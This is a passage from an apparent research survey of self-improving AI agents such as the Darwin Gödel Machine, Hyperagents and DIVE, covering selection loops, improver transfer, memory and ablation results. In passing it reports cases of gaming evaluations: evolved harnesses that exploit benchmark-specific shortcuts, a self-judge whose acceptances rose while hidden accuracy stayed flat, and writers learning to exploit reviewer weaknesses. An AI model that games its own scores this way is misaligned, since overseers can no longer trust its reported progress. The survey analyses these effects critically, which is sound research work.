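- a check for one-sided answers, which caught the agent that accepted 99% of papers, after which accuracy rose from 49% to 63%
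- a performance tracker that compares the average of the last five scores with that of the five before
- templates for building prompts, and a persistent memory for notes on what had worked

All of these are standard practice in software engineering. Zhang and colleagues credit features such as the tracker and the memory with the improver's later success, but they base this on reading the code and did not test the features by removing them one at a time. A sensible-looking feature can have no effect, as with a rule in AIDE²'s research agent that never changed any of its choices. The most useful change to the improver could well be the simplest one, which was to tell it what it was supposed to do.

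As in Promptbreeder, the improver has no score of its own, and the formula for choosing parents does not depend on how good an agent's children are. An agent with a better improver but an unchanged task agent therefore has no advantage at first. The better improver spreads only if the agent's children, which inherit it, score well enough to become parents.

### Measuring the improver on a new task

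Zhang and colleagues measure an improver by what it can do for somebody else's task agent. Their measure is improvement@k. An improver $M$ starts with a task agent $A$ and may produce up to $k$ new versions of it and its descendants, but it may not change itself. If $A^*$ is the version with the best score on validation tasks, and $S$ is the score on separate test tasks, then

$$\mathrm{imp}@k(M, A) = S(A^*) - S(A)$$

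They took one agent from each of the five earlier DGM-H runs and set it to work on mathematics grading. They did not pick the highest scorers. Instead, they looked for agents whose descendants had improved quickly, using the growth score

$$G(i) = \frac{1}{|D(i)|}\sum_{j \in D(i)} (\alpha_j - \alpha_i)\,0.6^{\,d(i,j)}$$

where $D(i)$ is the set of descendants of agent $i$, $\alpha$ is an agent's score in the earlier run, and $d(i,j)$ is the number of generations between the two agents. For example, an agent at 0.50 with two children at 0.60 and 0.55 and a grandchild at 0.70 gets $(0.060 + 0.030 + 0.072)/3 = 0.054$.

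With $k = 50$, the starting program's median improvement on mathematics grading was 0.0, and its best run improved by 0.130. The transferred hyperagents improved by 0.630, with a range of 0.540 to 0.630, although they had also scored zero at first. Agents from the hand-customised DGM runs improved by 0.0, but they were using the DGM's handcrafted instruction step, so their failure may be due to that step as much as to the agents.

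### The objection that two things moved at once

In their audit of papers posted up to 17 October 2026, Chen and colleagues pointed out that this experiment did not compare an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point. The transferred program contained both the improver and the task agent, so even a poor improver might have done well if the task agent's code was easy to adapt to grading.

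The version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November 2026 includes an experiment that tests the improver and the task agent separately. Each transferred agent was a chain of edits to the original code. Zhang and colleagues removed every edit to the task agent to transfer only the improver, and every edit to the improver to transfer only the task agent. They then ran each condition for 50 iterations on mathematics grading with its improver held fixed.

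| What they transferred | Improvement in each run | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The published medians match the individual runs, and the means calculated from those runs support the same conclusions. Transferring the improver alone worked as well as transferring both it and the task agent, and the worst run with a transferred improver gained far more than the best run without any transfer. The task agent seems to have mattered in one case, where the original improver gained 0.56 with it.

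The split is imperfect. Zhang and colleagues describe filtering the edits by file, so changes to shared files such as tools may have stayed in both conditions. But shared tools alone can't explain the result, because the runs with only the task agent would have had them too, and most of those runs gained little.

This result answers the objection. The task agent and the number of iterations were the same with and without the transferred improver, as a swap test requires, and the later improver did much better. On this evidence, DGM-H edited its improver and made it better.

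It is harder to say how much better the transferred improvers are. Each improver gets 50 iterations, but a later one may use more model calls per iteration than the original did, within the time limit. The original improver was also the same nearly aimless one as before, and its starting score of zero was again due to a formatting failure. According to notes that one of the grading agents wrote into its own prompt, about 35% of the solutions deserve full marks, so an agent that always gave 7 points in the right format would score about 0.35. The transferred improvers did much more than fix the format, but the test compares them only with a very low starting point.

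### Changing more, and running for longer

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues also let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from a random choice. Every run produced variants of the bandit rule that AIDE² also adopted. The median score, averaged over paper review and robotics, was 0.428 with random choice throughout, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the handcrafted formula. The differences are not significant, but the order fits the pattern in the other results, where self-modification improved a crude starting procedure and came close to the human-designed one without surpassing it.

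If gains in the improver compounded, a transferred hyperagent should pull further ahead of the original program the longer both run. Zhang and colleagues let both keep modifying themselves on mathematics grading for 200 iterations. The better improver gave the transferred hyperagents a large lead after 50 iterations, but the original program had nearly caught up by the end. The transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640 (0.550–0.720) and the original program 0.610 (0.510–0.680), which is not a significant difference.

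With their improver held fixed, the transferred hyperagents had already reached 0.630 after 50 iterations. Another 150 iterations, with the hyperagents free to keep changing the improver, raised the score only to 0.640. Zhang and colleagues note that gains get harder at higher scores, which may partly explain the small increase. But higher scores were possible. A human-designed grader scored 0.670 on the same test, and a run that started from that grader with a transferred improver reached 0.700.

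## What the selection loop contributes

A frozen model can write an edit to an agent, but usually neither the model nor anyone else can tell whether the edit helps without running the edited agent. In the DGM, a fixed, human-written selection loop does this testing. The more of the gain the loop accounts for, the more accurate it is to call the DGM a guided search, as critics do.

The selection loop discards edits that break the agent. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the DGM's edits left an agent that could still edit code. If every edit independently had that chance and nobody discarded the failures, a chain of ten edits would leave a working agent about once in 800 tries. The loop also keeps agents that look unpromising, such as the two of the best agent's ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. Finally, it divides a limited budget among parents, so attempts used on hopeless parents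 leave fewer for good ones.

### The DGM with parts removed

Zhang and colleagues also ran three altered versions of the DGM. In the first, the first agent did all the editing, while the archive and scoring stayed the same. The second had no archive and always edited the most recent agent that could still edit code. The third always chose the highest scorer as the parent. The starting agent scored 20.0% on SWE-bench and 14.0% on Polyglot.

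| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Children that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| First agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

Without the archive, the run gained 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, although the same model wrote the edits. One bad edit can cause this, because every later edit builds on the damaged version. Always selecting the highest-scoring agent recovered roughly two thirds of the loss on both benchmarks. The remaining third came from also selecting weaker agents.

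With a fixed editor, the run still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with the full system's 30, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. So more than half of the gain on each benchmark did not require changing the improver. The rest of the gain supports the builders' claim of self-improvement. The last column also supports it, because it suggests that later editors produced broken agents less often than the first agent did.

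These scores appear to come from single runs, and on Polyglot the full DGM leads the fixed editor by only five tasks out of 50, or 10 points. Repeat runs of the full DGM on Polyglot differed by only a few points, so the gap is probably not due to luck alone, provided the altered versions vary about as much.

### Does a good score predict good descendants?

The DGM favours high-scoring parents because its builders assume that a better coder is also a better editor of agents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested how well a score predicts what an agent's descendants will achieve. They call an agent together with all its descendants a clade, a term from biology. Its clade metaproductivity (CMP) is the quality one can expect of the best agent in the clade when the budget runs out:

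$$\mathrm{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\Big]$$

Here $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ at the end of the run, and $U$ is the share of tasks an agent solves. Nobody knows this value during a run, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it by pooling all the test results in the clade so far:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed in the clade}}{\text{tests taken in the clade}}$$

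Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children pass 3 and 2, while agent B passes 4 and its two children pass 6 and 7. The DGM would prefer A, which has the better score and the same number of children. The HGM includes the children's results in its estimates, which are 11/30 for A and 17/30 for B, so it prefers B.

To choose a parent, the HGM draws a random number for each agent from a distribution around its estimate and picks the agent with the highest draw. Agents whose clades have few tests have wide distributions, so they sometimes get the highest draw. As the budget runs down, the distributions narrow and the HGM increasingly picks the agents with the highest estimates. The HGM also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing a child that keeps failing. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number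 of agents, which allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues compared the HGM with the DGM and with SICA, a 2025 coding agent that builds on its best version so far. For each system, they calculated the correlation between the measure used to choose parents and the best score later found among an agent's descendants. They left the agent's own score out of that target, and for the HGM they also excluded the branch containing the best descendant, because otherwise the estimate would partly predict itself. The weighted correlations give more weight to predictions based on more tests.

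| Guide | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA's score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| DGM's score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| HGM's clade estimate | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

With a correlation of 0.285, scores account for about 8% of the variation in how well the descendants did. This weakens, but does not refute, the assumption behind the DGM's claim to self-improvement. Measurement error may explain part of the low correlation, because an agent's score after ten tests is very noisy. The clade estimate is steadier partly because it pools more tests.

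Metaproductivity also may not measure skill at improving agents. Children inherit their parent's code, so a clade can do well because its founder had good tools for fixing bugs, even if its members are no better at editing agents. The estimate is still useful for deciding where to search next.

One comparison started SICA, the DGM and the HGM from the same agent, which solved 40% of a 60-task SWE-bench set, and gave each system 800 tests. SICA reached 50.0%, the DGM 53.3% and the HGM 56.7%, so the HGM led the DGM by two tasks. The HGM's saving in computing time is clearer. It used 517 CPU-hours and the DGM used 1,231, though much of the difference may come from running edits and tests in parallel. A longer HGM run on the full benchmark raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related set, not used in that run, the resulting agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the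 agent it started from.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues also prove that a system that knew the true CMP could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions to accept or reject a rewrite. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs take no resources and that every edit takes the same amount. Under those conditions, the ideal self-improver adds only perfect selection to its source of proposals. However, an average over a few test results is only a rough estimate of the true CMP.

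### Getting more out of the same archive

The archive can also inform the next edit. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, point out that earlier systems base each edit on a single failed attempt and use the rest of the archive only to rank parents. Their system can also show the editor one agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. If a failure could have ten causes and only two are real, an editor that picks one at random is right 20% of the time, which rises to 50% if a comparison first rules out six of the false causes. Liu and colleagues stress that in this account the editor has a better diagnosis to work from but is no stronger.

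With this method, the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B improved from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot. The gain comes from archive records that the search would have produced anyway, but people designed the comparisons.

A system can also use the archive to forecast an edit's effect before testing it. Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, added a forecasting program to Hyperagents. If the program predicts that the child will score below its parent, the improver gets the forecast for each task and one chance to revise the edit. The system tests the child regardless of the forecast, so forecasting improves proposals but doesn't replace selection. The program also learns from its errors. In 19 of 28 comparisons, an updated version predicted later results better than the version in use.

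The best score so far on Polyglot, averaged over 40 generations, was 0.306 with forecasts and 0.210 without, a lead of 46%. When both systems had the same token limit, the lead fell to 10.9%, so much of the apparent advantage came from using more tokens.

### What the same budget buys without a search over harnesses

Budgets matter even more when the alternative is to leave the harness unchanged. Test-time scaling means spending extra computation on the task itself, for example by making five attempts and submitting the best. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with automatic harness evolution, in which a frozen model repeatedly rewrites the harness after seeing its results. Each method got five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table gives averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.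 Where tests were available, it shows the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts.

| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness rewritten for each task separately | 71.8% | 85.6% |
| One harness evolved for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |

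Evolving one harness for all tasks performed worst among the methods that used the budget, whether or not tests were available. With tests, single attempts under harness evolution succeeded 69.7% of the time, barely more than with the starting harness. Most of the rise to 79.0% therefore came from having five tries.

An evolved harness can be reused, whereas five attempts have to be made again on every task, and someone with a new problem often has no tests for picking the right attempt. These advantages count only if the harness works on new tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, chose among them on 10 more and tested the winners on the remaining 34. The average score on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

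However, five rounds is a short search, and 34 tasks are too few to detect a small gain. The improver also stayed fixed, so we can learn little from the experiment about systems like Hyperagents that can rewrite their own improver. Still, the experiment shows that a rising score during harness evolution is weak evidence of a better harness.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues got the opposite result in unfamiliar games. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the rules by playing, rewriting the harness during play raised the score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents wrote their own tools, such as one that compares successive screens. On five longer games from a benchmark called EdgeBench, the gains were 13.3% and 8.5%. The budgets matched here too, but rewriting was compared only with repeated revision under a fixed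 harness, and each harness was for one game. Rewriting may have helped because the games leave more room for improvement than Terminal-Bench and give feedback throughout.

In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) split the gains from harness evolution into three parts. They gave the starting harness as much computation as the evolved one and attributed any improvement to test-time scaling. They then disabled every benchmark-specific shortcut they could find in the evolved harness and counted the drop in performance as overfitting. The remainder is the most that could carry over to other tasks, since they may have missed some shortcuts.

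In the 21 settings with a significant gain, overfitting explained an average of 54% of the gain and test-time scaling explained 14%. One harness for a very small model solved every search task in ALFWorld, a simulated household, without calling the model. It used 503 lines of fixed rules, including a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found. The share of the gain that neither factor explained was largest on SWE-bench, at 54% to 100%. But in two of the five SWE-bench settings, the evolved harness did worse than the original on new tasks.

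### A strong generator without selection, and the reverse

How much the selection loop contributes depends on how good the model's edits are. Suppose a capable model edits an agent repeatedly and nobody tests the results. If 60% of the edits raise the agent's score by one point and 40% lower it by two, the agent loses an average of 0.2 points per edit. A filter that rejected every harmful edit would turn that loss into a gain of 0.6. With a better model, whose edits help 90% of the time, the agent gains 0.7 points per edit without the filter and 0.9 with it.

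Results from real systems are mixed. The DGM without its archive came close to this thought experiment and hardly improved, and Hyperagents without an archive usually failed too. In Wang, Zhu and colleagues' runs without tests, GPT-5.4's score dropped from 75.3% to 69.7% after it rewrote its own harness. But the agents in *SelfSearch* improved over ten generations with no task scores to guide them. Such cases should become more common as models write fewer harmful edits.

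The opposite thought experiment keeps strong selection and makes the changes blind. Hintze (2026) built something close to it in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. A tiny language model writes out a program, and a fixed environment runs it. The program trains a new model to write out the same program, and the cycle repeats. Occasionally a model gets a character wrong, and these copying errors are the mutations, which happen whether or not they help.

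Over three generations of the simplest version, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies. The other 17 had errors, and none of them could reproduce. In one, a garbled file name kept the environment from finding the new model. Selection removes all such offspring, but that leaves it no working variants to build on. With only 17 cases, up to about 16% of such errors could still be harmless. But about half of the DGM's edits, which were far larger, left a working agent. Being able to reproduce and being a working agent are different standards, but a language model clearly breaks programs less often than random errors do.

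Blind mutation was of some use in these experiments. When Hintze added text that never runs to the program, some errors became harmless and later generations inherited them. In further experiments, selection improved the replicators only in the traits it acted on, and their other traits drifted. When the mutations changed the weights directly, a lineage broke down, froze, or, in Hintze's words, "adapts a little and stalls". Most mutations do harm, so selection favours accurate copying, but a model that copies perfectly produces no variation to select from and no longer evolves.

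These experiments were short and used very small models, and natural selection has achieved far more with blind variation over a much longer time. A capable generator also contributed to the experiments, since Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first program.

### Can the credit be divided?

Suppose a system makes 100 proposals, 2% of them are useful, and the loop detects half of the useful ones, so the system keeps one useful change on average. Doubling the generator's success rate would raise that average to two, and so would a loop that detects every useful change. Both improvements together would raise it to four. Of the three extra changes, one needs only the better generator, one needs only the better loop, and the third needs both, so no experiment can determine which of them produced it.

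On SWE-bench, removing the archive reduced the DGM's 30-point gain by 27 points, and keeping the editor fixed reduced it by 11. These reductions are 90% and 37% of the gain, which add up to 127%. On Polyglot, the corresponding shares add up to 142%. The shares don't have to add up to 100%, because each experiment measures what one part adds when the others are in place.

If the effects of the selection loop and the generator multiply, no fixed share of the improvement can be credited to selection. Researchers can still measure what changes when they replace one loop or generator with another, for any pair they test. A critic who credits selection for the improvement because the DGM fails without it must also credit the frozen model, since the DGM fails without that too.

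### Are the people who choose the tests the real improvers?

A critic can argue that whoever sets the goal deserves credit for the improvement, however much the agent and the selection loop each contribute. A pigeon breeder improves the pigeons by deciding which birds mate, and we don't usually say that the pigeons improve themselves. On this view, the people who chose SWE-bench play the breeder's role because they set the goal that the agents are selected for.

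The usual reply is that every learner is judged by an outside standard. A student doesn't write her own exam, and a physicist doesn't decide how an experiment turns out, yet both get credit for what they learn. An outside standard also protects them from fooling themselves.

The breeder comparison fits Hintze's replicators better than the DGM. A pigeon doesn't control how its young will differ from it, whereas a DGM parent writes the difference, with help from o1's diagnosis. But the student comparison gives the DGM too much credit. An exam that returns only a grade doesn't teach the subject, but the DGM's diagnosis prompt contained the private tests, so the examiners' material also shaped the next edit. Researchers also made the HGM's search more efficient by rewriting the rule for choosing parents, which no agent in either system could do. That work makes people improvers here, whereas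 choosing a test alone would not.

Under a rule Xie proposes for such cases, everything that affects a claimed property must belong either to the machine or to its host, and improvement counts as the machine's own only if the machine can rewrite and pass on the rules that produce its successors. By that rule, the DGM's editing tools belong to the agent, while the formula for choosing parents belongs to the host. Xie also wants the author of a change to be separate from its judge, but places both the model that writes the code and the compiler that checks it inside the machine. So a judge can be independent of the author without being a person. A compiler can check whether code is valid but not whether it is useful, so the machine needs a further standard for usefulness.

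### When the standard moves too

Some systems let the evaluator change as well. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), agents evolve together with the learned evaluators that score them. In one experiment, the agents wrote papers and the evaluators reviewed them, and the share of papers that a panel of reviewers accepted rose from 21.8% to 40.5%.

A higher acceptance rate can mean better papers or more lenient reviewers. If old writers get 20% of their papers past old reviewers and new writers get 40% past new ones, both explanations fit. To tell them apart, the same reviewers have to judge the old and new papers, and those reviewers must not share the weaknesses that the writers learned to exploit.

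Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's answers, while accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. Anyone who saw only the judge's verdicts would have concluded that the model was improving.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* guards against this by scoring new evaluators on a held-out dataset with known answers. It also gives later reviewers hard cases by reusing machine-written papers that a since-replaced reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer was equally strict with human and machine writing. The standard for the agents therefore changes during the search, but the evaluators are still scored on a dataset that the search doesn't change.

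## What accumulated context and memory add

A selection loop discards most of what it tests, but the records of those tests can survive and influence later edits. They are one of several things that can persist while the weights stay fixed. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe the arrangement compactly. On a task $\tau$, the agent produces a series of actions

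$$e \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau, C), \qquad C = R(\tau, M \cup S, B)$$

where $\theta$ is the weights and $C$ is the stored text that the model receives with the task. $M$ holds records of past attempts, $S$ holds lessons drawn from them, and $R$ is a retrieval procedure that picks whatever fits a budget $B$. Since $\theta$ is fixed, experience can reach the model only as text, or as tools that the harness runs for it.

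### What can persist

| What persists | How it changes later behaviour | What erasing it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The current prompt | The model sees the task so far, including its own mistakes | The thread of the present task |
| Logs of past attempts | The model can copy what worked and avoid what failed | Evidence that no summary can restore |
| Written lessons | The model follows a general rule without rereading the attempts behind it | The effort of drawing the lessons again, if the logs survive |
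| Skill libraries | The model reopens a procedure and follows it, or runs it as code | Procedures that the agent has to work out again |
| Tools | The agent can do something new, or do it more reliably | The new ability |

Turning logs into lessons takes judgement. *Memory as Belief* (2026) prompts a model to extract rules and checks that would help with similar problems, but to leave out the answers. If every attempt failed, the model may write only a warning or a check. Other systems store procedures. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites Voyager, a 2023 agent that builds a library of skills it can run as code.

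Logs contain information that is lost when an agent reduces them to lessons. If an agent infers from twenty logs that it should search the drawers first, and then keeps only that rule, it can't reconstruct the logs or check later whether the rule was right.

### Is this learning, or only retrieval?

A common definition of learning is a lasting change in behaviour that results from experience. An agent fits this definition if it fails at a task, writes down why and succeeds at similar tasks a week later. The definition doesn't specify where the change is stored, and someone who saw only the agent's behaviour couldn't tell whether its weights or its files had changed. On this argument, the agent has learned in every functional sense.

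The opposing argument is that the model itself does not change. Given the same text, it produces each possible answer with the same probability on the last day as on the first. Only the text changes, so the agent is looking things up in a growing record.

The clerk comparison works well for stored answers. If an agent's notes contain the answers to 100 questions, it will get those right but do no better on new ones. If the notes contain a rule that the agent inferred from those questions, it may also do better on new ones. Inferring a rule from examples and applying it to new cases is much of what people mean by learning, even if the agent can do this only because of the model's training.

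Wiping an agent's notes returns it to its starting point, which shows that the learning was stored in the notes and not in the weights. It doesn't show that the agent never learned, just as we wouldn't conclude that a person never learned something because a brain injury erased it.

If a different model improves as soon as it is given the notes, it has benefited from experience it never had. The gain is stored outside the weights, as it is with a harness that also helps other models, though a model too weak to follow the notes gains nothing. *Learning on the Job* tests this by freezing one model's memory, giving other models read-only access to it, and comparing how each performs with that memory and with none.

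"The Extended Mind", a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, discusses a human version. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls the address and goes. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she thought about it, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. Their argument relies on Otto using the notebook constantly, being able to consult it easily and trusting it automatically. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, though they are less sure that this is necessary.

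An agent's memory file can meet all these conditions if the harness puts it into every prompt. A large archive is a harder case because the agent has to search it and may not do so. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents answered or acted before checking evidence already in storage. So by Clark and Chalmers' standard, whether the notes belong to the agent depends partly on how the harness uses them.

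Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, two critics of the extended mind, object that relying on something doesn't make it part of one's mind. This objection matters less for software agents, since we can ask whether they learn without attributing minds to them. A bigger limitation is that Otto's notebook mostly stores facts, and people also learn skills they can't write down. After brain surgery, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner found that he still got better over three days at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising.

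A frozen model with a log can read that it has practised, but the practice has not changed the model. Tools partly make up for this, since a better editing tool works just as well if the model knows nothing about its history. Describing the agent as an unchanged model reading new material is therefore most accurate when it accumulates logs and least accurate when it accumulates tools.

### Facts, tasks and learning

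A personal assistant that notes its user's preference for morning meetings has stored a fact. If it gets better at booking trips, including trips unlike any it has booked before, it has improved at a task. If an outdated note causes a mistake and the assistant starts dating its notes, so that it makes fewer such mistakes in any later job, it has improved at learning. To test whether its learning has improved, one could erase everything it knows about users and trips, keep only its rules for taking notes, and compare it with a fresh copy in a new job.

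Xue and colleagues mainly tested how well agents store and reuse facts and procedures. Their benchmark has 204 short sessions in 26 scenarios and clears the agent's context after each session. Each later task runs once with access to what earlier sessions stored and once without. They tested seven models in the Hermes agent framework, with scores from 0 to 1. Storage raised scores by 0.23 to 0.37 on tasks that required a stored fact, but by only 0.03 to 0.19 on those that required a stored procedure. Scores without storage were broadly similar for both kinds of task, so a difference in room for improvement probably doesn't explain the gap. In some cases, the agent had solved the workflow but left it in the transcript instead of saving it as a skill.

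Memory can also make an agent worse. With one model, MiniMax-M2.7, storage raised the average score by 0.13 in Hermes but lowered it by 0.08 in a framework called Agent-Zero. On tasks that required a stored fact, Agent-Zero's score fell by 0.27.

The difference between scores with and without memory can be misleading too. Xue and colleagues added a rule to Hermes that makes the agent check its storage before it answers from memory. This difference rose from 0.13 to 0.17, but only because the score without memory fell further (from 0.53 to 0.38) than the score with memory (from 0.66 to 0.55).

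The benchmark doesn't test whether agents get better at learning, that is, whether they can improve how they decide what to store, retrieve and update. Xue and colleagues leave that to future work.

### DIVE and the skills a model writes for itself

*DIVE* (Xiong, Payani and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for improving a frozen model at a type of task, such as Sudoku, without a stronger model as teacher. The model solves practice problems, and a verifier that has the answers marks each solution right or wrong. The verifier may also report a timeout or a formatting error, but it never explains a mistake. The model has to work out what went wrong and write a skill, a short text with procedures, checks and common errors for that type of task.

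Since a revision can remove good advice or fit a few unrepresentative examples, DIVE develops up to ten separate populations of skills from different samples of the practice problems. The model revises a skill by repairing a failure, trying something new, shortening the text or combining several skills. A bandit rule like the one in AIDE²'s research agent favours the kinds of revision that have helped so far. Partway through, the model also invents new kinds of revision based on the history of the run. This is a small step towards improving at learning, because experience changes how the model produces the next skill, although the surrounding procedure stays fixed.

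In the full version, DIVE keeps up to ten skills that work well together. Each skill produces an answer to a new problem, and the frozen model picks the best answer. The table shows average accuracy on new problems from six kinds of mathematical and logical task. The column for methods without skills gives the better result from two ways of using extra computation, a majority vote over several answers and a tree search.

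| Model | One plain attempt | One skill | Best search or vote without skills | Up to ten skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 52.3% | 60.7% | 74.3% | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.9% | 81.9% | 86.8% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.6% | 71.7% | 79.4% | 86.1% |

The single-skill column, with a gain of 8 to 12 points, is the clearest evidence that the model's notes helped, because the model still gives just one answer. With ten skills the gain is much larger, but GPT-5-nano then needs about 11 model calls per problem, and extra computation also helps a lot without skills. The lead over the best method without skills is 7 to 10 points. GPT-5-nano with DIVE still cost less per problem than the larger GPT-5 with worked examples in its prompt ($0.088 against $0.153) and scored slightly higher (81.5% against 79.8%).

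Xiong and colleagues also gave one model's skills to other models. Skills written by the small Qwen3.5-9B raised Qwen3.5-27B from 59.6% to 81.2% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 73.9% to 90.5%. Both did about 5 to 6 points better with skills they had written themselves, either because those skills suited them better or because stronger models write better skills.

These transfer results overstate the benefit of the borrowed skills, because the models using them also got several attempts at each problem. Compared with the best search or vote without skills, the borrowed skills added only 1.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 3.7 for DeepSeek. A cleaner test would give the receiving model the same number of attempts without skills and let it pick the best answer in the same way.

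### SelfSearch and its two ablations

DIVE's skills help with a type of task. Records of earlier attempts at self-modification, rather than benchmark scores, guide the agents in *SelfSearch*. Each record contains the reasoning, the tool calls and their results, and the code changes from one round of editing. The agents can also run their own checks on the code.

The starting agent is a modified version of the DGM's. Two lineages develop side by side for ten generations. The "capability" lineage is instructed to find something the agent can't do well and build a reusable tool for it, and the "adaptive" lineage to improve how the agent changes course when a plan fails. The researchers wrote these instructions and refined the general ones over pilot runs, so people still shaped the search. In each generation, both agents read the two records from the previous generation and edit a copy of their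 own code. Older records are dropped, so information from earlier generations persists only if it is carried forward in the code.

In one setting, GPT-5.6 Sol edits the agents and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna solves the test tasks. In the other, DeepSeek V4 Pro edits and V4 Flash solves. The largest gain was on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the capability agent raised Luna's score from 43.8% to 55.1%, while the adaptive agent reached only 44.9%.

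Two ablations on SWE-bench Verified each removed one component. In the first, agents could not read past records, but their code changes still carried over. In the second, the starting agent made all the edits and could still read the records. The table gives the average success of the two final agents on 120 tasks.

| Version | GPT-5.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 75.0% | 81.7% |
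| Full SelfSearch | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| No past records | 74.2% | 83.8% |
| Fixed improver | 74.6% | 83.8% |

Removing the records lowered unrounded scores by 2.1 points with GPT and 2.9 with DeepSeek, and keeping the improver fixed lowered them by 1.7 and 2.9. The adaptive GPT lineage, however, did slightly better with the fixed improver, at 75.8% against 75.0%, a difference of one task.

The overall differences are hardly larger. Out of 240 results (two agents on 120 tasks each), removing the records reduced the number of solved tasks by 5 and 7, and keeping the improver fixed reduced it by 4 and 7. Chance alone could produce such gaps. DeepSeek's starting agent and final capability agent had different outcomes on 12 of the 120 tasks, or 10%. If two equally good versions differ on 10% of 240 results, one will typically come out about 5 ahead by chance ($\sqrt{24} \approx 4.9$). The data are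 therefore compatible with both no effect and an effect of 5 or 6 points.

All four gaps are in the same direction, which is mildly encouraging. But both ablations in a model setting are compared with the same full run, so one lucky run would widen two gaps. Each condition also had only one search, and a second might have produced different tools. If 10% of results differ, an experiment would need about 1,250 results per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.5 points, and it would also have to repeat the searches. With GPT there is little gain to explain, because the full version solved only 3 more of 240 than the starting agent would have.

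The code changes show the effect of the records more clearly. In generation 6, GPT's adaptive lineage built a tool for reading long records. One generation later, it used this tool to study the other lineage's record and copied a text-search function from it. It also noticed that several short excerpts could still add up to an oversized response, and the next generation set a limit. The final agents used the text search on 8.6% of the 269 test tasks but never used the record reader. So the records led to one tool that helped only with self-modification and another that was also useful elsewhere. The ablations are too small to show whether the record reader led to better successors.

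### Withholding what the improver has learned

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* proposes a more precise test for robots, the frozen-knowledge control. Suppose an improver $I$ has repaired a robot's training several times and kept notes. Its knowledge was $K_0$ before these repairs and is $K_1$ afterwards. Researchers then give it new failures $F$ and have it design a training procedure twice, once with each body of knowledge. The notes have made it a better improver if

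$$J\big(I^{K_1}(F)\big) > J\big(I^{K_0}(F)\big)$$

where $J$ is the success of a fresh robot learner after training with the procedure. The model, the tools and the budget are the same in both cases. If the result is equally good without the new notes, the earlier gains came from something else, such as extra trials or human help.

Holding the improver fixed, as in the DGM and SelfSearch ablations, can show that revising the improver helped, but not which acquired knowledge was responsible. The frozen-knowledge control keeps the improver and removes only what it learned. This is easy when the knowledge is in files, because researchers can restore an earlier copy. If the knowledge is in the weights, restoring the earlier weights also changes the improver.

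The new failures must also differ from the old ones. If a robot keeps dropping cups and the improver reapplies last month's fix, it has only retrieved a patch, which the survey would report as reuse. The improver has learned something about making repairs if it worked out from the cups how to tell a slipping grip from a badly placed one and uses that for a different failure.

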